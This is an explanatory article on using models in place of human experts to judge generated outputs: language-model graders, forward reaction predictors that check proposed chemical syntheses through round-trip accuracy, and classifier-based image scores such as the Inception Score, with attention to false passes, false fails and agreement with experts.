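# Using a Model to Judge Generated Outputs in Place of Human Experts

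## What a model judge is, and the argument for using one

A model judge is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human grader. Researchers use one when the outputs can take many acceptable forms, such as a recipe for making a molecule, a realistic image or a summary of a court ruling. For molecules, the judge may be a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. For images it is usually a classifier, and for text it is now mostly a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a set of guidelines for documenting such evaluations, attributes the spread of language-model judges to their low cost, scale and strong agreement with human verdicts. Agreement is harder to establish than cost or scale, and the case for replacing human graders depends on it.

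### Why generated outputs are hard to score

The easiest way to grade an output is to compare it with a reference answer, a recorded output that someone has marked as correct. This method fails when a good output differs from the reference. One example is retrosynthesis, the task of working backwards from a molecule to starting materials that would make it. The usual score for this task was top-N accuracy, which is how often a model's first N suggestions include exactly the starting materials in the database. *Evaluation Metrics for Single-Step Retrosynthetic Models*, a 2019 workshop paper by Schwaller, Nair and colleagues, gives the example of 5-bromo-2-methoxypyridine. Patents record at least four reactions that yield it: a bromination, a methylation, and two that attach the methoxy group by substitution on the ring. A model that proposes the methylation gets no credit if the test set contains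 the bromination instead. Top-N accuracy therefore measures how well a model retrieves database entries, and those entries are probably not the best reactions.

The same problem arises in mathematics, even when a question has one right value. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a widely used matching program had rejected, and had two language models recheck them. The models agreed that 87,000 of the answers (38.5%) were correct. Most of the mismatches came from ordinary words in the answer, formatting, or notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. The count depends on model judges, but the researchers read 200 of the answers the models had accepted and found only one that was wrong.

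Experts can recognise a good answer in an unfamiliar form, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, specialists compared deliverables without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours just writing the scoring guides, at about $29.50 per guide, while a language model produced one for two cents. In chemistry, an expert's opinion does not settle whether an answer is good, since Schwaller and colleagues would want a laboratory experiment after it.

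### The basic terms, in ten graded outputs

The generator is the model whose outputs need grading. The model judge is a separate, fixed model whose score for an output replaces a human grade. The human standard is the set of verdicts, usually from experts, that the judge stands in for. A false pass is an output that the judge accepts but that is bad by the human standard, and a false fail is an output that the judge rejects but that is good by the human standard.

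The table below applies these terms to ten invented answers to the request "Name a prime number between 20 and 40", for which the reference answer is 23.

| Output | Matches reference | Human standard | Model judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | yes | good | accepts | correct |
| 29 | no | good | accepts | correct |
| 31 | no | good | accepts | correct |
| 37 | no | good | accepts | correct |
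| "31, since no smaller prime divides it" | no | good | accepts | correct |
| "twenty-nine" | no | good | rejects | false fail |
| 27 | no | bad | rejects | correct |
| 33 | no | bad | rejects | correct |
| 39 | no | bad | rejects | correct |
| 41 | no | bad | accepts | false pass |

Exact matching rejects five of the six good answers. The judge does much better, rejecting only one good answer and accepting one of the four bad ones. Because these two errors cancel, it accepts six answers, the same number as the human grader. The errors therefore don't change the generator's average score, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the accepted answers, since one in six is bad.

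Real judges are seldom so balanced. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers that contained some statements from a checklist and lacked others, then had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark which statements each answer contained. It marked 10.4% of the absent statements as present and 0.1% of the present ones as absent. Zhu could measure these error rates only because the right verdicts were known from how the answers were built. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, computed from verdicts alone, was 0.52 for both the judge and a scorer that made no errors.

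Replacing a matching program with a model can also exchange one kind of error for another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a matching program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model on the same set accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script marked a correct function wrong because of the box drawn around it, while OpenAI's o3 gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

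### Three kinds of judge

Some judges predict the consequence of an output. For example, when a model proposes starting materials for making a molecule, a reaction predictor can compute what they would produce. Round-trip accuracy is the share of proposals for which the predicted product is the desired molecule. Other judges compare sets of outputs statistically, as the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance do using an image classifier's outputs on thousands of pictures. The third kind grades an output directly, usually by following written instructions. In *FrontierScience* (2026), for instance, the language model GPT-5 marks answers to research questions against a ten-point scoring guide, and an answer needs seven points to count as a success.

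A statistical comparison of sets doesn't judge individual pictures, so it has no false passes or false fails as the table defines them. It errs when it ranks one generator above another and people would rank them the other way. The three kinds still share a rationale. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, offered their classifier score as "an alternative to human annotators", and Schwaller and colleagues cited that precedent when they began using a reaction predictor to evaluate syntheses.

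### Borderline cases

A unit test runs a piece of code and checks that it returns the expected result. A proof checker confirms that a formal proof establishes its stated conclusion. Both are fixed and separate from the generator, and both save a great deal of human reading. Neither is a model judge, because each verifies a property that someone has written down and does not imitate a person's verdict. These checks typically fail when the written property differs from the one people care about. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of problems for Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its automated checks certified 398 defects, including statements whose assumptions contradict one another, so that any conclusion follows from them. Lean is correct to accept a proof of such a statement, but the proof is not evidence that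 a model solved the intended problem.

Passing software tests also doesn't guarantee that an expert would accept the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among them. Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them to validate one particular change. Anyone who treats passing tests as a substitute for a maintainer's approval needs the same kind of evidence as someone who substitutes a model judge for an expert.

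The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) comes closer to being a model judge, but the definition excludes it because it is not fixed. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator scores outputs, but it changes throughout training, so the same image can receive different scores at different stages. Each generator also has its own discriminator, so there is no common scale for comparing two generators. Salimans and colleagues started from this problem and addressed it by using a classifier that had already been trained.

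The word "separate" excludes a model that grades its own output, but a separate model can still be closely related to the generator. The automated grader for GDPval runs on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it tracked human experts less closely on the outputs of capable OpenAI models than on those of other developers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which language models inflated the scores of models from their own family. A judge from the generator's family still counts as a model judge here, but whether its errors overlap with the generator's has to be measured.

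### The argument for substitution

Chehbouni and colleagues identified four assumptions in the literature on language-model judges: that the models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Scale and low cost are reasons to want a model in place of human experts, but they don't show that its scores mean the same thing as theirs. An argument that they do needs four premises, whether the judge is a language model, a reaction predictor, or a classifier.

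1. Competent human verdicts are the right standard. This is false if the graders lack expertise or clear criteria, or if a fact such as a laboratory result overrides their opinion.
2. On a tested sample, the judge matches human verdicts about as well as the graders match one another. This is false if agreement between judge and humans falls clearly below agreement among humans.
3. The outputs that need scores resemble the tested sample. This is false if they come from a different kind of task or a generator with different habits.
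4. Nobody selected those outputs, or trained the generator, to score well with the judge. This is false if someone kept the highest-scoring candidates or used the score as a training signal.

Therefore the judge's scores can replace human ones.

The case for relying on human verdicts is strongest where nothing else could settle the question. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) hold in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct label in such cases. That is reasonable for the quality of a chatbot's reply, but a chemical synthesis can be tested in the lab, so a chemist's verdict on it is a proxy for whether it works. Human verdicts also change. When Salimans and colleagues showed annotators their mistakes, the annotators became better at spotting flaws and rated the same generators lower. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their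 projects had previously merged.

Premise 2 compares the judge with human graders instead of requiring perfect agreement, because the graders themselves disagree. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider the grader a full substitute. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test, and Omar and colleagues extended it to data in which different people grade different items. The version by Omar and colleagues repeatedly draws a small panel of human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the panels drops. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth of its original level. For example, if human agreement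 is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, or 95 with the best prompt for each, so the premise has to be tested for each task.

It also shows very little when people barely agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning with an agreement of 0.09, which almost any judge could match. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A judge with a good agreement rate can still be consistently biased in one direction. The errors of many independent graders tend to average out, but a judge as lenient as the one Zhu measured will be lenient on every batch. Premise 2 therefore has to cover the direction of the errors as well as their number.

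Resemblance to the tested sample has to include the mix of good and bad outputs. Suppose the judge in the table keeps its error rates, accepting a quarter of bad outputs and rejecting a sixth of good ones, but now scores a generator that is right only one time in ten. The share of bad outputs among those it accepts becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{5}{6}} \approx 0.73,$$

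up from one in six. The error rates can shift as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak generators and only 17% from strong ones.

Premise 4 can fail even when every output looks ordinary. Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's work on GDPval partly by generating four submissions for a task and having a GPT-5 grader pick the best. This method favours any submission the grader scores highly, including bad ones it overrates. If the same grader also gave the final marks, its mistaken choices would count as successes.

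## Checking proposed chemical syntheses with a reaction predictor

Chemists can plan a synthesis by working backwards from the target molecule. They choose a bond that a known reaction could form, split the molecule there on paper, and work out which simpler molecules, or precursors, would react to make the target. They repeat this step on any precursor they can't buy, until every branch ends in one they can. A single-step retrosynthesis model automates one backward step, and a search program applies the model repeatedly to build a whole route. The reaction predictor used to judge the retrosynthesis model is also called a forward model, because it works from precursors to product.

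### Molecules as text

Most of these models represent molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a string of characters. Letters stand for atoms, matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring, and parentheses enclose side branches. Benzene, for example, is written c1ccccc1, where each c is an aromatic carbon and the 1s show that the first and last carbons are bonded. A full stop separates molecules, so one string can hold a whole set of precursors. Retrosynthesis can then be treated as translating a product's string into the string for its precursors, and reaction prediction as the reverse.

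One molecule can be written as several correct strings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. A program converts two molecules to a standard form before comparing them, so exact matching in chemistry avoids most of the formatting errors that make it unreliable in mathematics. When a suggestion doesn't match the database, its chemistry usually differs from the recorded chemistry.

### How much exact matching misses

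Top-N accuracy mostly tests recall of a database, and later work indicates roughly how many of the errors it counts are near misses. Tran, Roh and Coley (2026), in *Quantifying the failure modes of current one-step retrosynthesis models*, tested five models on three collections of reactions and loosened the matching rule in several ways. Accuracy over the first ten suggestions rose by 2–3 percentage points when they ignored stereochemistry (the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space) and by 12–15 points when they ignored leaving groups (the parts of the precursors that don't end up in the product). In one of the leaving-group mismatches, a model suggested a reductive amination, a feasible way to make the product, where the literature reported a substitution. Others may be real mistakes, since the leaving group helps determine whether a reaction works.

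In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had organic chemists rank unlabelled precursor sets for 131 products by how feasible the synthesis looked. The chemists preferred the model's suggestion to the recorded one in 71.8% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret, because 57.9% of the model's first suggestions on the full test set were identical to the recorded ones, and identical sets should tie. Either the 131 cases contained unusually few identical pairs or the 71.8% includes ties.

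An advantage of exact matching is that somebody has carried out the recorded reaction. Tran and colleagues regard recovery of published routes as the only objective evidence of feasibility short of doing the experiment. A match is therefore strong evidence that a suggestion is good, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it, so the forward model is used to separate good suggestions from bad ones among the mismatches.

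### The check, step by step

The check that Schwaller and colleagues described in 2019 has three steps.

1. The retrosynthesis model receives the string for the desired product and returns its N most probable sets of precursors. It finds them by beam search, which builds several strings in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones as they grow. The number it keeps is the beam size. Each set includes reagents, which contribute no atoms to the product, as well as the reactants that do.
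2. A forward model with fixed parameters reads each set and predicts the product.
3. A program compares the predicted product with the desired one. If they are the same molecule, the suggestion passes.

If the test set records the bromination route to 5-bromo-2-methoxypyridine, exact matching rejects the methylation route. The forward-model check accepts the methylation route if the model predicts the target from that route's ingredients, regardless of which route the test set records.

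The reason to trust the forward model is that its task is better defined. A given mixture usually has one main product, but a product can have many sets of precursors. In *Transformer Performance for Chemical Reactions*, Jaume-Santero, Bornet and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network in both directions on patent reactions. Without information about reagents, it predicted the recorded product for 84–85% of test reactions and the recorded reactants for only 52–55%. Some of that gap must come from exact matching counting good alternatives as errors, so the gap overstates how much harder the backward task is.

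Recorded reactions are mostly ones that worked, so a model's accuracy on them doesn't show whether it can identify reactions that would fail. Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, point out that the forward model in IBM's planning system was trained only on successful reactions. Such a model predicts a product for any mixture, even one that would not react. A pass is therefore better evidence of which product would form than of whether the mixture would react at all. Schwaller and colleagues also used the same architecture, the Molecular Transformer, for both the generator and the judge, so the two may share errors.

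### Round-trip accuracy, coverage and diversity

Write $z_{ij}=1$ if the forward model recovers product $i$ from suggestion $j$, and $z_{ij}=0$ if it doesn't. For $N$ products with $k$ suggestions each,

$$\text{round-trip accuracy}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{ij},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le k} z_{ij}.$$

Round-trip accuracy thus counts suggestions, while coverage is the share of products with at least one suggestion that passes. The two can rank a pair of models in opposite orders, as in this invented case with two products and five suggestions for each:

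| | Product A | Product B | Round-trip accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 of 5 pass | 0 of 5 pass | 5/10 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Model 2 | 1 of 5 passes | 1 of 5 passes | 2/10 = 20% | 2/2 = 100% |

A chemist willing to read five suggestions might well prefer Model 2, which offers a way to make both products, but a search program that follows up every suggestion would waste most of its time on Model 2's failed suggestions.

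Neither number shows whether Model 1's five passes are five different ideas or one reaction in five solvents. Schwaller and colleagues therefore also measured diversity, the number of different passing precursors per product after removing molecules already on sale. Their 2020 paper, *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using transformer-based models and a hyper-graph exploration strategy*, counts diversity by reaction class and adds a fourth metric, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much probability distributions differ. They used it to detect whether a model favours the reaction classes that dominate its training data.

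The 2019 paper reports how the first three metrics change with the beam size. For a model trained on a million patent reactions and 900,000 generated textbook reactions, and tested on 10,000 unseen patent reactions, the results were:

| Suggestions per product | Round-trip accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.6% | 94.2% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 82.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 80.8% | 97.5% | 3.2 |

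Longer lists include less probable suggestions, so the share that passes falls slightly, while the chance that at least one passes rises. With 20 suggestions for an average product, about 16 pass, but the diversity column shows that these amount to only about three different ones.

A generator can therefore raise its round-trip accuracy by repeating safe suggestions. *Enhancing diversity in language based models for single-step retrosynthesis* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite strategy. It added a marker to the input to steer the model towards a particular type of reaction, then collected suggestions for every type. Over 20 suggestions, an ordinary model had a round-trip accuracy of 79.5%, and its passing suggestions included 1.9 classes of reaction on average. The most varied of the steered models averaged 5.3 classes, and coverage rose from 96.6% to 97.9%, but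 round-trip accuracy fell to 62.0%. Some of the extra failures were unavoidable, since not every type of reaction can produce every molecule. Still, choosing between the two models by round-trip accuracy alone would favour the one that gives chemists fewer options.

### What chemists made of the passes

In all these results, the forward model makes the final judgment. Jaume-Santero and colleagues compared its judgments with those of people. Their retrosynthesis model reached a round-trip accuracy of up to 87% without reagent information, but matched the database for at most 55% of products. At least three in ten of its first suggestions therefore passed the check without matching the record, and the forward model's judgment is the only evidence for these.

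They drew 447 such suggestions at random and recruited ten experts with master's degrees in chemistry and ten with doctorates. One expert from each group graded each reaction as "wrong" if it was not physically consistent, "semi-correct" if it was physically consistent but lacked the expected outcome, and "correct" if it was a valid alternative to the recorded reaction.

Both groups judged 362 of the reactions (81%) to be not wrong and 18 (4%) to be wrong. They disagreed on the other 67 (15%). The share of false passes is therefore 4% if a reaction counts as bad only when both groups judged it wrong, and 19% if one group was enough. Even 19% may be too low, because "not wrong" includes semi-correct reactions, which lack the expected outcome. A check that the precursors give the desired product should arguably reject them.

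The experts agreed less than the headline suggests, concurring on only 18 of the 85 reactions that at least one of them called wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.27 if each group is treated as a single rater. Some disagreements were about facts. In one case, only one of the two graders, a chemist with a doctorate, recognised that strongly reducing conditions can turn a Boc group, which protects an amine, into a methylamine.

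The sample can't test the premise that a judge should match people about as well as they match one another, because it contains only reactions that the forward model had passed. The model agreed with the master's group on 89% of them and with the doctorate group on 87%, while the two groups agreed with each other on 85%. A judge that passed every reaction it was given would have obtained the same figures.

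For the same reason, the experiment didn't measure false fails. Jaume-Santero and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have accepted some of the suggestions that failed the check. Without the rate of false fails, nobody can tell whether round-trip accuracy is higher or lower than the true share of good suggestions. Suppose 80% of a model's suggestions pass and a tenth of those are bad. The true share is then 72% if every failed suggestion is bad, but 82% if half of them are good.

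### Reactions unlike the training data

Jaume-Santero and colleagues drew their test reactions from the same patent collection as their training data. Retrosynthesis models would be most valuable for proposing reactions outside that collection, but the forward model can't be relied on for those reactions either. In *Assessing the extrapolation capability of template-free retrosynthesis models*, Choe, Chen and Jung (2026) tested this case by sorting patent reactions by template, a description of which atoms and bonds change. They put reactions with the most common templates, which account for 80% of all the reactions, in the training set and those with rare templates in the validation and test sets. In the larger of their two datasets, the 383,784 training reactions use 232 templates, while the 48,730 test reactions use 19,321, or about 2.5 reactions per template.

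Four generators trained on the common reactions almost never recovered the recorded precursors of the rare ones. The best did so with its first suggestion 0.22% of the time. Choe and colleagues then ran the round trip on the suggestions whose templates were absent from the training set, using a forward model with a different architecture from all four generators. The share of first suggestions that passed was 6% for a plain transformer, 8% for Chemformer (a transformer with chemical pretraining), 18% for MEGAN and 29% for GraphRetro. MEGAN and GraphRetro edit molecular graphs rather than write strings.

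These low figures could mean that most of the new suggestions are bad, or that the forward model fails on unfamiliar chemistry. For the two string-based generators, the pass rate fell from around 30% for the hundred most popular templates to under 5% for those ranked below 10,000, which is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, Choe and colleagues examined the five new templates that each generator proposed most often and found errors in both directions.

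The clearest false pass came from the plain transformer. It proposed making a sulfoxide by oxidising a sulfide, a routine type of reaction, but the oxidant was a chlorinated pyridine peroxyacid with no known precedent. Choe and colleagues think the model invented it by analogy with mCPBA, a standard laboratory oxidant. The forward model accepted suggestions of this type 91% of the time. It accepted another template 92% of the time, although one of the starting materials, a strained five-membered ring, is too unstable to keep as a reagent. In both cases the predicted product might be right if a chemist could obtain the ingredients. No step of the check tests whether that is possible, so a larger sample of suggestions would not reveal the problem.

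The forward model also produced equally clear false fails. Chemformer proposed a plausible way to make aryl ketones by acylation, and the forward model accepted it 0% of the time. It also rejected every instance of MEGAN's most frequent new template, which converts an amine into an amidine and has a precedent in the literature. The forward model rejects these whole types of reaction, so the errors don't average out over many suggestions, and a generator that learned more of this chemistry would get a lower score.

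Choe and colleagues selected at most 20 templates for inspection, based on frequency, so the examples show that both kinds of error occur but not how often. The new reactions that proved sound were mostly similar to known ones, such as protecting a sulfur atom with a silyl group where reactions in the training data protected an oxygen.

### Opinions, precedents and experiments

Choe and colleagues searched SciFinder, a database of the chemical literature, and counted a reaction as feasible if they found a similar transformation and infeasible if they didn't. This rule is more generous than exact matching, but it still counts a sound reaction as infeasible if nobody has published a similar one. It can also count an infeasible reaction as feasible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction* that a small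 change in a molecule's functional groups can stop a reaction that looks plausible from the literature.

A chemist's opinion stands in for a laboratory test of whether a reaction works, so a forward model that replaces the chemist is two steps removed from that test. An experiment could settle a disagreement between two chemists about how a Boc group behaves under reducing conditions, but a third opinion or a better forward model would not.

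Sadowski and colleagues defend using chemists' judgment as the standard on practical grounds. Chemists will reject a route without trying it if it contains a reaction for which no method exists, so they decide which routes reach the laboratory. This is a good reason to consult them about which proposals are worth attempting, but it doesn't show that they are right about the ones they reject. A model that imitates their judgments will also reproduce any unwarranted caution. None of the studies described here tested the disputed reactions in a laboratory.

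### One name for several calculations

Published values of round-trip accuracy are often not comparable. Choe and colleagues define it as the share of targets for which at least one of the top K suggestions leads back to the target, which Schwaller and colleagues call coverage. For a fixed set of targets, this share can't fall as K grows, because a target that has succeeded with three suggestions still succeeds with five. Yet in Choe and colleagues' results table, GraphRetro's score falls from 29.15% with one suggestion to 28.05% with five, and the plain transformer's falls from 5.95% to 5.91%, while the other two models' scores rise. The table covers only the new reactions, so the set of targets may have changed with K. If it didn't, the numbers must be averages over suggestions. Either way, they don't follow the stated definition for a fixed test set.

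Other papers look only at the first suggestion. Jaume-Santero and colleagues do this, and so does *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026), which reports coverage separately. Lan and colleagues average over all the suggestions, as Schwaller and colleagues did, and count an unreadable output as a failure. Applied to the two invented models above, with Model 2's passing suggestion ranked last for each product, the three calculations give very different answers:

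| Calculation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion only | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all suggestions | 50% | 20% |
| At least one success | 50% | 100% |

Even with the same formula, the score depends on how many suggestions are counted. Lan and colleagues report that their model scores 90.1% on its first suggestion and 62.7% over its first ten. The number counted can also change which model ranks higher. On first suggestions, EditRetro, an earlier generator, scores 81.5% and another generator, GLN, scores 66.0%, but over ten suggestions EditRetro scores 44.4% and GLN scores 57.4%.

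The judge's settings also differ between papers. Lan and colleagues take a single prediction from the forward model, whereas Choe and colleagues define a suggestion as acceptable if the target appears anywhere among several predicted products. The second rule is more lenient, and becomes more lenient as the list of predictions gets longer. Two generators can be compared meaningfully only if they are evaluated with the same forward model, number of suggestions, formula and treatment of invalid outputs.

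### From one step to a whole route

Planning programs chain many single steps together, and researchers have usually scored them by search success rate, the share of targets for which the program finds any route that ends in purchasable materials. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) reports that single-step models whose top five suggestions include the recorded answer 60–80% of the time yield even higher whole-route success rates, of 85–94%. The rates are high because the metric doesn't measure whether the steps work. A route fails if any of its steps fails, so with five independent steps that are each right 80% of the time, only about a third of routes would be entirely right. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that matching routes against published ones gives no credit to a new and better route.

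Liu and colleagues extended the round trip to deal with this problem, with drug design in mind. Programs that design drugs often propose molecules that nobody has made, so there are no published routes to compare with. The round-trip score takes such a molecule $m$ through three stages. A planner $g$ proposes a route to it. A forward model $f$ then begins with the route's purchasable starting materials and predicts the product of each step, using its own predictions as ingredients for the later steps. Finally, a program measures the similarity between the molecule that comes out and the original:

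$$S(m)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(m,\,f(g(m))\big).$$

Sim is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. The maximum is 1, and Liu and colleagues count a route as passing only if it scores exactly 1. A score of 0.9 therefore has no tested meaning and doesn't indicate a 90% chance of success.

Liu and colleagues' evaluation of the score is more informative than the one by Jaume-Santero and colleagues because it includes routes that failed. The planner found routes for 1,027 of 1,068 known molecules. Liu and colleagues counted a route as feasible if its starting materials matched those of a published route. To judge the remaining 501, they searched SciFinder and drew on the expertise of two co-authors, both doctoral students in organic chemistry. Judging these routes took five days, whereas the forward model takes about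 five milliseconds per reaction.

| | Passes the round trip | Fails the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible route | 599 | 39 |
| Infeasible route | 185 | 204 |

The paper reports that 76.4% of the routes that passed the check were feasible, compared with 62.1% of all the routes the planner found, so the check helps. By the same counts, it rejected only 6% of the feasible routes but accepted 185 of the 389 infeasible ones, or 48%. A chemist could use it to discard some bad routes while losing few good ones, but a pass alone would be weak grounds for starting laboratory work.

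Even the 6% is probably too favourable, because Liu and colleagues trained the forward model on all of their roughly 916,000 reactions, including those used to build the test routes. Only 16 of the 526 routes that matched a published one failed the round trip (3%), compared with 23 of the 112 that Liu and colleagues found feasible by other means (21%). The 21% is the better guide to new molecules, although it comes from a small sample and depends on the judgment of people who were evaluating their own metric. The count of false passes is also uncertain, because some routes without a precedent may work.

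Liu and colleagues then scored seven programs that design molecules to fit a protein, using 10,000 molecules for each. The share of molecules with at least one passing route among five ranged from 2.9% for LiGAN to 22.1% for Pocket2Mol. Much of this share does not depend on the forward model, because any molecule already on sale automatically scores 1. Such molecules account for 14.8 of Pocket2Mol's 22.1 percentage points, so the round trip contributed about seven.

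The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that the measured error rates apply to new molecules, which the forward model was meant to judge. In the test on known molecules, 76% of all routes passed, including nearly half of the infeasible ones. Among Pocket2Mol's molecules that aren't on sale, only about one in twenty passed with the planner's first route. Either the planner found no route for most of them, or the forward model rejected a far larger share of routes than it did for known molecules. If the forward model was responsible, the error rates from the known molecules don't describe its behaviour on the new ones.

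### Alternatives to a single forward model

Several recent systems combine the forward model with other checks or replace it. *RetroPlanner* (2026) uses a forward model alongside a plausibility filter and averages each result over the steps of a route. This can hide a serious fault, because a ten-step route with one impossible step would score 90% even though it could not produce the target. *ReTRACE* (2026) scores steps with a feasibility classifier and shifts the average towards the worst step. A language model also reviews low scores and can raise them, up to a cap, but cannot lower them. This review changed the scores of 23.1% of steps on one set of targets and 10.7% on another. It can correct false fails, but it cannot catch an invented oxidant that the classifier has approved, and each mistaken correction adds a false pass.

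Sadowski and colleagues, who work at the chemistry software company Molecule.one, focused on false passes. Their system accepts a reaction only if a language-style model rates it probable, a classifier trained on real and artificially corrupted reactions rates it plausible, and a database contains at least one reaction with a related pattern of bond changes. To study the errors, the company had chemists with doctorates label more than 4,500 generated reactions on a four-point scale from "safe bet" to "nonsense". Few bad reactions passed all three checks. The classifier was best at catching reactions that would occur at the wrong site or not occur at all, while the database search was best at catching transformations with no plausible mechanism.

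In a test on 32 new drug-like targets, chemists found no nonsense reactions in the routes that the combined system returned. A forward model alone was not enough to achieve this. The tradeoff was that the system returned no route for some targets. Requiring a precedent also rules out new types of chemistry by design. The company both built the system and ran the evaluation, so an independent test on other targets would be useful.

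Precedent can also be used to grade suggestions. Tran and colleagues describe ChemCensor, which rates a suggestion from 0 to 5 by comparing the reacting atoms and their surroundings with documented reactions, but they consider both it and round-trip accuracy coarse approximations of experimental feasibility. Other groups have brought people back into the evaluation. *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026) proposes a model that draws on expert knowledge to score whole routes on fixed levels, so that a score has meaning beyond ranking routes against each other. In *SureRoute* (2026), an expert chemist inspected every system's top suggestions for chemical risks, and exact matching used references that experts had validated. This expert review makes the verdict on each route more credible, but it takes expert time that the forward model was supposed to save.

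## Scoring generated images with a classifier

Researchers usually score thousands of generated images together, using the outputs of a network trained to classify photographs. A reaction predictor can check each proposed synthesis against the molecule the chemist wants, but a generated face has no such target because any realistic face is acceptable. Scoring many images together also lets researchers check whether the generator produces many different faces, as a good one must.

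### Why generative adversarial networks needed an outside judge

Researchers developed the first widely used score of this kind because GANs had no common measure of quality. The rate at which a generator fools its discriminator doesn't measure image quality, because a high rate can result from either excellent images or a poor discriminator. Discriminators also change during training and differ from one generator to the next. Researchers can compare many other generative models by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples outside its training data, but *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) explains that a GAN has no explicit formula for this probability.

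Salimans and colleagues first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. With handwritten digits, the workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, little better than guessing. With CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, they were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers themselves scored above 95%. The researchers suspected that the workers didn't know the dataset well or weren't motivated enough. The results also varied with the task setup and with feedback on mistakes. A generator's human score therefore depends partly on how practised the raters are, and scores from two studies are comparable only if the raters had similar instructions and experience.

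### The Inception Score

As an alternative, Salimans and colleagues proposed using Inception v3, a classifier that had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For an image $x$, the classifier outputs $p(y|x)$, a probability for each class $y$. Averaging these probabilities over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, the overall mix of classes. The Inception Score is

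$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image but assigns different images to different classes. The idea is that a clear object should produce a confident prediction, and a varied generator should produce many kinds of object.

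Three simple cases show how the formula works, assuming that the classifier is completely confident about every image.

- The images are spread evenly over ten classes. Each image has probability 1 for its own class, which makes up a tenth of the total, so the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)=\log 10$ and the score is 10.
- All the images belong to one class. Each prediction is identical to the average, so the divergence is 0 and the score is $e^0=1$, the minimum.
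- The generator has memorised one training photograph from each of the 1,000 classes and produces them equally often. The divergence is $\log 1000$ and the score is 1,000, the maximum.

The score therefore measures variety between classes but not within them. A generator that repeated the same ten pictures could still score 10, and one that never creates anything new can get the highest possible score.

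The original evidence for the score was encouraging. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 1% of CIFAR-10 samples, the annotators' accuracy at telling generated images from real ones dropped from 78.7% to 71.4%. Real images scored highest, and models that had collapsed into producing a few near-identical pictures scored low.

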